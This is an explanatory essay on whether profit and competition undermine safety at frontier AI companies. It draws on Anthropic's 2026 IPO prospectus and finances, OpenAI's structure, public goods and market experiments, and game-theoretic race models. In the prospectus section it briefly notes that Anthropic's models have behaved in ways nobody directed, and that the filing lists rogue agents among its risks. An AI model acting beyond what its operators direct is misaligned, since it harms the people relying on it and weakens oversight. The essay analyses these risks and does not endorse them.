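# Profit and restraint in AI companies: incentives, voluntary commitments and corporate governance

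## The question, the companies and the money at stake

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, while their companies compete to build and sell it. Testing for longer, delaying a release or stopping a training run costs money and can let a rival get ahead. People inside and outside the industry disagree about what could make a company do these things anyway: its leaders' conscience, customer pressure, public promises, an unusual corporate charter, or the law.

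A US company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must file a prospectus describing its business and its risks. On the cover of its October 2026 prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers shares and gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In the same document, it warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, an article from Barron's, counts 88 risk factors. The first is that Anthropic's models have already behaved in ways that nobody directed.

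Some of this is routine. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, and that leaving one out invites lawsuits. Still, Anthropic gave an unusually large share of its draft, which leaked in September, to risks. They took up about 80 of 261 pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for the rocket company SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A writer at The State of AI adds that talk of extinction had until then done Anthropic little harm and had even served as branding, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. None of this shows how likely Anthropic's managers think a catastrophe is.

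Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). In a message marking the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He also undertook to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes part of the message.

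### Who owns the companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a for-profit company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its board. OpenAI's investors include Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, which together committed $110 billion in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. A trust elects a majority of its directors, and its seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes.

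Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, where Google's two founders hold most of the votes. Meta, also a listed company, develops its models in-house, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of its votes. Alphabet and Meta pay for AI largely with advertising revenue. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, belongs to his company SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026.

Google competes with Anthropic, but it also sells Anthropic computing power and holds a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has also committed $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary, according to the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. So two of Anthropic's rivals earn money when it grows and would lose some if it slowed down.

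### The money

Some of the published figures are more reliable than others. US securities rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in a prospectus, but they let a company include unaudited figures for part of a year. The audit requirement covers Anthropic's 2025 results, which the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported from the leaked draft. The 2026 figures are the company's own and come from an amended filing of 2 November.

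OpenAI is still private and publishes no such accounts. Its numbers come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The revenue figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* comes from Bloomberg's source, and the figures for the latest funding round in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* come from CNBC's.

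| Company | Measure | Amount | Standing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, subject to audit | Los Angeles Times |
| Anthropic | Operating loss, 2025 | about $8 billion | Annual accounts, subject to audit | Los Angeles Times |
| Anthropic | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company-stated | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic | Operating loss, third quarter 2026 | $567 million | Company-stated | The Tech Portal |
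| Anthropic | Purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing | about $895 billion | Company-stated | The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic | Value at the offer price, counting staff options and restricted shares | about $1.5 trillion | Price investors paid | The Tech Portal |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss, third quarter 2026, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares | $10.9 billion | Press report of figures given to investors | Interfax-Ukraine |
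| OpenAI | Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources | Nairametrics |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion is only a rough guide. OpenAI's growth may have stalled since. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), its sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Most of Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is a non-cash charge on convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, which Anthropic had to book as their value rose. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how the business is doing.

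The commitments matter more for the question of restraint. Reported totals vary: $518 billion in the September draft, more than $800 billion in NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*, and $900.9 billion in the Barron's article, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion in commitments without fixed dollar amounts. Several of the contracts are non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. About $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. A pause that cut sales would not reduce the amount due.

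Anthropic can still probably afford a pause of some months. At the end of September, before the share sale, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the year's commitments. A pause of several years does not look affordable, because about half of its total commitments are due by 2030 and customers could leave in the meantime. Five customers supplied a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract. OpenAI is less able to fund a pause itself, because its quarterly losses exceed its revenue and investors must cover the shortfall. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn but lowered the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure.

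Far fewer figures are available for spending on safety. Anthropic gave none in the leaked draft, where it called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. It has said separately that, by its own count, safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July.

### Four terms

An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a company's conduct that falls on people outside its transactions. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning, for example, earns money from its customers while keeping its neighbours awake. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, applies the idea to Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). Chakravorti points out that the prospectus treats harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to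 Anthropic, and leaves out the harm the company's products might do to everyone else. The omission breaks no rules, because a prospectus exists to inform investors, but it does show that a company's ordinary accounting leaves out harm to outsiders.

Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model for safety work costs a company $2 billion in sales, and that releasing it immediately carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $50 billion and other people $950 billion. The company's expected loss from release is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would lose by waiting. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so delay is much better overall. This conflict can arise even if nobody means harm and the company judges the odds correctly. The gap between the company's expected loss and the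 total widens as the possible accident grows, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep, such as a supermarket's announcement that it will sell only free-range eggs by 2030. Amodei made one in September 2026 when he said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company.

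A **credible commitment** is a promise that others can expect to be kept because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. A builder who agrees to pay £500 for every day he runs late has made one, as long as no other job would pay him more than £500 a day to stay away. A promise can be sincere without being credible in this sense, and calling a promise credible or not is not a judgement of the promiser's character.

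A **fiduciary duty** is a legal duty to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. Company directors owe one to the company and its shareholders. Courts leave directors wide discretion over everyday decisions, so the duty seldom forbids an extra month of testing. It constrains them most when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing an offer as high as Musk's, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police public debate. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to loosen this constraint by requiring directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

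### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI companies often begin with whether their leaders are greedy, but the answer settles less than admirers or critics tend to assume. The evidence on Anthropic's founders points both ways. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, though Barron's notes that the pledges are non-binding. Even if the founders are sincere, Anthropic must still pay for its computing contracts.

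A separate question is whether decent people in a competitive market can act on their scruples. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that frontier labs are "gambling with our lives". He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the company on similar grounds, telling TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

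Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has publicly taken the opposite position. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote in a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei's listing-day promise is similar to Altman's remark, but it is in some tension with his company's prospectus. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too. The promise and the prospectus are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic will check its own models thoroughly, unless doing so would leave the company far behind its rivals.

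The third question is whether institutions can change what is profitable. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compares AI with airlines, which people judge by whether the planes arrive on time and do not crash. Airlines seek profit as much as other companies do, but regulators, courts and frightened passengers make crashes so expensive that the profit motive itself pushes airlines towards maintenance. A reader could accept that AI executives are honourable and that competition overwhelms them, and still be hopeful that institutions can change the incentives.

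### Two opposed starting points

One camp holds that profit will override safety unless the law intervenes. Its argument starts from an externality: a company that does not bear the full cost of an accident will spend too little on preventing one, and investors will press it to spend even less. On this view, voluntary promises make up the shortfall only while they are cheap to keep. The Los Angeles Times columnist recalls Google's motto at its own stock market listing in 2004, "Don't be evil", and the US government's charge seven years later that Google had deceptively breached its users' privacy. One company's history cannot prove a rule, but in this case a stated purpose did not prevent the conduct that critics feared. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution makes a narrower objection, about outside evaluators' access. She says it remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until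 companies settle and publish the terms.

The other camp answers that companies have enough reasons of their own to be careful. If a model breaks into a customer's systems, the company loses the customer and faces a lawsuit. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that investors' immediate worry about "model misbehavior" is whether the companies can grow at all. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment, and Coxon himself had joined Anthropic because of it. Executives and their families would also suffer in any catastrophe, whereas the bar owner does not share the harm to his neighbours. On this view a richer company is a safer one, and Amodei argued as much when he said that the money from the listing "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing".

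Few people or companies hold either position in its pure form. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose incidents. Part of the dispute is therefore about who writes the rules. Amodei later proposed that the leading labs agree on common standards under a waiver from competition law. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that this would let a small group of companies with shared commercial interests set limits for everyone else.

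The two camps also predict the same behaviour when caution costs little or helps sales, so a company's conduct then cannot show which camp is right. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She expects Chinese open-source models that will answer almost anything to be one source of that cost, and wonders whether American companies would then rethink some of their guardrails.

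## What experiments show about self-interest and restraint

Kreps's test of a company is what it does once its stated purpose becomes costly. Philosophers have argued for centuries about the broader question of how far people will act against their own interests. Economists now also study it by giving volunteers real money and a reason to keep it.

### Hobbes, Smith and Madison

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people act voluntarily only for some good to themselves, but one of his best-known arguments does not need that premise. If most people would be content with modest security but a few enjoy conquest, the majority must build up power too or be overrun. For similar reasons, Hobbes thought it rash to keep one's side of a bargain first when nobody can force the other party to follow. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever breaks an agreement.

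Adam Smith's best-known remark, from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), is that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. His earlier book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), opens with the claim that even selfish people care what happens to others, and argues that people learn to judge their own conduct as an impartial spectator would. The two books are compatible, since the baker may well be kind even though his customers don't depend on his kindness to eat. Self-interest is enough in this example because selling bread benefits both the baker and his customers. It doesn't protect neighbours who breathe the smoke from his oven.

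James Madison treated the dispute as a problem of design. In Federalist 51 (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution, he wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Because officials are not angels either, he argued, a constitution must also control the government. Madison saw elections as the main control, but as a further precaution he wanted to divide power among several offices and give each office-holder the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. He did not think everyone was a knave, and he argued in Federalist 55 that republican government depends on virtue more than other forms do. But he worried that an arrangement that works only under good people would fail when less virtuous people took office.

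### The public goods game

Economists study the conflict between private and shared interests with the **public goods game**. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including any who gave nothing. A player who gives *g* tokens therefore earns:

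20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the total that all four players give)

A player who gives a token gets 0.4 tokens back, a net loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If each player gives either everything or nothing, the results are as follows.

| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 32 | – |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
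| One | 8 | 28 |
| None | – | 20 |

A player gains 12 tokens by switching from giving everything to giving nothing, whatever the others do. But if all four give nothing, each ends with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would have had if all had given everything. A player who gives everything while the others give nothing does worst, ending with 8.

Safety work at a frontier lab resembles a contribution to the project when one company pays for it and everyone, including rivals, benefits from the lower risk. The strength of the comparison depends on the giver's return, which is 0.4 tokens for each token contributed in the game. If that return were more than one token, even a selfish player would give everything and the dilemma would disappear. People who expect careful companies to win customers are in effect claiming that the private return on caution is high.

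### Most people give if others give

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how one person's giving depends on other people's. Forty-four students in Zurich, none of them studying economics, played the game in groups of four. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table stating how much he or she would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A four-sided die picked one student in each group whose table would count, so any entry could cost the student real money. Each student played only once, so nobody could give in order to build a reputation.

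Half of the 44 students gave more when others gave more. Economists call such people conditional cooperators. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators preferred to give a little less than the others. Another 13 students chose to give nothing, however much the others gave. Six raised their contributions until the others averaged about 10 tokens and then cut back, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

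The study tested only 44 students. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, which Herrmann and Thöni ran in Russia and published in 2009. They found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of behavior among the other participants.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the usual decline in giving to players' habit of giving slightly less than others. The habit does little harm in a single round, but it adds up, so giving can fall a long way without anyone becoming greedier. Suppose, for illustration, that four players start by giving 10 tokens each, and each then gives 80% of what the other three averaged in the round before. By the fifth round each gives about 4 tokens. If one of the four never gives anything, the other three each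 give less than 1 token by that round.

Jared Kaplan defended Anthropic by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A conditional cooperator would say this, but a free rider could too. Outsiders can tell the two apart only when competitors hold back, because a conditional cooperator then holds back as well.

### What punishment changes

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play ten rounds of a public goods game without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied between sessions. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had given and could then pay to reduce that person's income. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and cut the target's income for the round by 10%. Larger penalties cost more per point, up to 30 tokens for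 ten points. In some sessions, groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while in others the experimenters reshuffled them every round.

Many students paid to punish others even when they were about to move to another group and would get nothing back for it. A selfish player would never do this, so in theory the threat of punishment should have no effect. In the reshuffled groups, players gave 58% of their tokens on average when punishment was possible, two to four times as much as when it was not. Without punishment, giving fell almost to zero. In the session that began with ten rounds without punishment, giving recovered once punishment was allowed.

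In an earlier working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) reported that in the final round, between 53% and 75% of students gave nothing when there was no punishment, while 82.5% gave everything they had when there was punishment and groups were fixed.

Even mild penalties can make free riding less profitable than giving. A lone free rider whose three partners give everything earns 44 tokens. If each partner spends one token to assign him a single penalty point, he loses 30% of his earnings and keeps 30.8 tokens, slightly less than the 32 he would have earned by giving everything too.

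These students punished free riders themselves, without the sovereign Hobbes thought necessary, out of what Fehr and Gächter describe as strong negative emotions towards free riders. The laboratory made this easy because every player could see exactly what the others had given and could punish them at once. An AI company sees little of its rivals' safety work and has few lawful ways to fine them. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities keep shared rules, stressed both monitoring and penalties. Customers, employees or courts might punish AI companies that free ride, but they first need to know which companies those are.

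### Does trading weaken moral restraint?

Nobody in the public goods game buys or sells anything. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the German economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested the effect of trading by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were real surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

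Legal Planet (2013), a law blog, describes the three settings. Some participants chose alone between 10 euros and the life of their mouse. Others bargained in pairs, and the mouse died if the buyer and seller agreed on a deal. A third group traded in a market of seven buyers and nine sellers. Of those who chose alone, 45.9% took the money. In the larger market, 75.9% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less. The share in the two-person market was also much higher than 45.9%. The setting made little difference for goods with no moral weight.

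Falk's explanation was that people in a market have excuses. In the University of Bonn press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), he sums up one of them as "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." This was partly true in the larger market, which had nine sellers and only seven buyers. At least two sellers had to go without a deal, so a seller who withdrew on principle could make room for another.

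Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the AI industry in similar terms. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), a radio interview transcript, she says the frontier labs are racing to build something each considers inevitable. A company that believes this will also tend to think that holding back would change very little.

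A sizeable minority of traders refused to make any deal. According to *Markets Tempt*, a web page that quotes the study, they made up 22.2% of traders in the two-person market and 24.1% in the larger one. In another version where people chose alone, 27.1% turned down even 50 euros. These measures are not identical, but they suggest that trading influenced people who were undecided more than those who firmly refused.

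The comparison has a serious flaw. People who chose alone decided once, while traders had ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price at which each seller was willing to deal across those rounds. If the rounds are independent, someone with a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten. Some of the gap could therefore have come from repetition rather than from markets.

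Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two explanations. They gave 404 students in Zurich a choice between sharing up to 20 Swiss francs and having the experimenters donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. Some students bargained over the money in pairs, while others decided without bargaining. In each group, some decided once and others ten times. To check that the choice was a moral one, the experimenters asked another 62 students how most people would judge taking the money, and 61 expected disapproval.

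Bartling and colleagues found the same gap as Falk and Szech when they, too, compared one-off individual choices with repeated bargaining. After holding the number of rounds constant, they concluded that repetition, not market interaction, caused the erosion. They also noted that economists have no standard definition of a market, so it is debatable whether two people dividing a fixed sum are in one.

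This suggests that markets themselves did not erode restraint, at least in this experiment, but it is little reassurance about AI companies. A frontier lab must choose between caution and revenue with every new model. If repetition erodes restraint, the fact that a company held back once does not show that it will do so the fifth time.

Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao had already found more encouraging behaviour in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2015). In their laboratory market, sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third person or a more expensive one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the more responsible product and paying extra for it, even when competition between sellers increased. Participants in China traded the harmful product more often, although outside the market they had shown just as much concern for others.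 Restraint can therefore survive competition when enough customers will pay for it, but in both countries buyers showed less concern than people making a comparable choice alone.

### How sincere people reach profitable conclusions

In all these experiments, people know what harm they are doing or what benefit they are withholding. Executives at frontier labs seldom know this so clearly. They have to judge how dangerous a model is and whether another month of testing would help, and they can err in the profitable direction without feeling greedy.

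*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) describes **self-serving bias**, the tendency to confuse what is fair or true with what benefits oneself. In the experiments it reports, pairs of students negotiated a settlement based on a real lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same evidence and earned money for accurately predicting the judge's award, but students playing the plaintiff predicted a higher award than those playing the defendant. When students learned their side only after reading the evidence, the gap shrank and many more pairs settled. This suggests that having something to gain had changed how students read the evidence.

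Warning people about the bias did not help much, because they expected their opponents to have it. Making them list the weaknesses of their own case worked better. A company could similarly require the people who favour releasing a model to write down the best case against it. It could also set its standard for release before anyone knows what the model would earn.

The bias can have the most effect where evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in AI safety. Toner told her radio interviewer that there is no settled science of developing advanced systems safely and that all the companies are improvising. Two honest people can disagree about whether the same test results show that a model is ready. If one of them holds shares that will rise when the model is released, neither can easily tell how much the shares influenced that person's judgment.

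### From students to executives and boards

Most of this evidence comes from students playing for small sums. They earned about $21 each in the study of conditional cooperation and about $32 in the study of punishment. A board deciding whether to delay a product worth billions is in a very different position, and there is less research on people who run companies.

One exception is *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives* (2004), in which Ernst Fehr and John List compared chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry with students. One player sent money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the recipient decided how much to send back. The executives sent more and returned more than the students did. The result may not apply to AI executives, but it does not support the idea that people who reach the top of a company are greedier than everyone else.

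Fehr and List also found that explicit threats to fine people for returning too little made both groups less trustworthy. This complicates Madison's argument, because rules written with knaves in mind may discourage decent people. It also seems at odds with the success of punishment among the Zurich students. One possible reason is that the students were punishing people who had let a whole group down, whereas a sender who threatens a fine is protecting his own money.

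An executive's situation probably matters more than temperament. Players in the public goods game receive 20 tokens every round, however badly they did in the last one, but a company that keeps earning less than its rivals because it holds back has less to spend on chips, and its investors may replace the managers. Directors also handle other people's money, which gives them a respectable reason to choose the profitable course. They decide as a group, so they can share the guilt, as Szech thought traders in the mouse experiment were partly doing.

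Other differences favour companies. The experimenters kept players anonymous and prevented them from building reputations, to isolate their motives. Companies have reputations and can sign contracts, so they may be able to sustain cooperation that anonymous students could not. The experiments are good evidence that many people will hold back if others do, and will pay to punish those who don't, but poor evidence of how many billions a particular company would give up.

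On The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026, Toner drew a practical conclusion close to Madison's. When the subject turned to whether Sam Altman is trustworthy, she replied that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She therefore argues for different structures and for involving more people with a wider range of views. Toner is not neutral about Altman, since she voted to dismiss him as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, but her argument applies equally to an executive she admires. An honest leader can still misjudge a risk when taking it seriously would be expensive, and a colleague with nothing to gain from the product's release is more likely to notice the mistake.

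One objection is that OpenAI already had such a structure. Its directors used their power to remove Altman, yet he returned and Toner resigned. That counts against relying on formal power alone. Madison argued that the people who hold a check on power also need the practical means to enforce it.

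## How competition makes caution costly

A company can have honest directors with real power over its chief executive and still decide that caution would put it too far behind its rivals, which keep working while it tests.

### How a careful company loses ground

If a frontier lab spends four more months testing a finished model while a rival releases a similar one straight away, the delay first costs the lab sales. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-month gap would not necessarily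 cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, since many customers would keep using the older model if they could find nothing better, but a rival's new model gives them a better option.

Lower sales leave a careful company with less money for chips and salaries, and investors may prefer to back a rival that is growing. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems have a reason to leave. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, add that the leading company can secure scarce hardware, data and talent before the others do. The careful company therefore starts its next model later and with fewer resources, even if it spends no more time testing that model than its rival does.

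A cautious company eventually also loses influence over the rest of the industry. Anthropic gave this as a reason in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

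Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneers' research and see what customers want. If that is true of AI, there is little reason to rush. That would change if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because a small lead could then grow by itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not build such systems.

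### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. They would say two competing labs face a **prisoner's dilemma** if the payoffs looked like those in the table below. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists Company A's payoff first and Company B's second.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
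| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. If B is careful, A earns 3 points by being careful and 4 by being hasty. If B is hasty, A earns 0 by being careful and 1 by being hasty. A earns one point more by being hasty in either case, so haste is its dominant strategy in game theory terms. B is in the same position, so both companies are hasty and earn 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both were careful. A promise from B to be careful does not help, because A does better by being hasty even if it believes the promise.

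The incentives change if rushing past a careful rival yields only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers distrust the product or a court imposes a fine. A now does best by being careful if B is careful, since 3 is more than 2, but still does better by rushing if B rushes. Mutual care and mutual haste are both stable because neither company gains by changing course alone. This is a **trust game**, also known as a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

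Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care then earns A an average of 3*p*, and haste earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better if *p* is more than one-half. In the original dilemma, haste earns 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than 3*p*, so haste is better however much A trusts B.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between developers more likely. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, even while competing. Each factor is either the level of trust or one of the numbers in the table. The last column gives a change that would lower the trust needed in the trust game from one-half to one-third.

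| Factor | What it means for two labs | Change in payoff |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | None |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 3 rises to 4 |
| Low exposure | A careful lab loses little to a hasty rival | 0 rises to 0.5 |
| Low advantage | A hasty lab gains little from a careful rival | 2 falls to 1 |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are hasty | 1 falls to 0.5 |

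Labs also compete again with every new model, which can make even the original dilemma manageable. Suppose each company is careful until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. The company that rushes first earns 4 once and 1 in each later round, instead of 3 each time. Care is worthwhile as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. But this depends on companies noticing when a rival has rushed, and safety work is hard to see from outside. Askell and colleagues also warn that if AI advances very quickly, the race may be more like a single round.

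The table suggests that whether a possible disaster deters companies from rushing depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose that, in the original dilemma, haste by either or both companies lowers each one's payoff by 10 points on average. If A expects B to be careful, A does better by being careful too, earning 3 instead of −6. If A is certain that B will rush, care earns −10 and haste −9, so A still rushes, and would do so however large the loss. A company's belief that somebody else will go ahead anyway can therefore do as much damage as greed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker model, in which the winner gains so much that players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is.

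### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how much safety teams would give up when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

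A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 minus its **enmity**. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and both know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.0. If the leader chose total safety, its score would be 0.5. The follower could then win by setting its own safety just under 0.5, which would give it a nearly even chance of success instead of a certain loss. To prevent this, the leader must cut its safety to 0.5. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins with a 50% chance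 of disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

Averaged over all the capabilities that two such teams might have, the probability of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%. It falls to one-third if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take more risks with safety, but the stronger team wins, and it has less need to take them. If the teams do not know their own capabilities, the probability falls to zero. Neither team can tell whether the race is close, and with a µ of 2 a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning too little to justify the extra danger.

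The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the risk when they have some information. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that would reduce enmity. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building highly capable general AI first. Adding teams raises the risk in this example, but lowers it in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. A higher µ always lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

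The finding about information is compatible with Askell and colleagues' call for companies to be more open so that they can trust each other, because the two papers are about different information. A company has a reason to rush if it learns that a rival is only a month behind, and a reason not to if it learns that the rival has kept its safety promises. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy about capabilities can make agreements harder to reach. AI companies publish their models' test scores, which can encourage rivals to rush, much more readily than they let rivals inspect their safety work, which could build trust.

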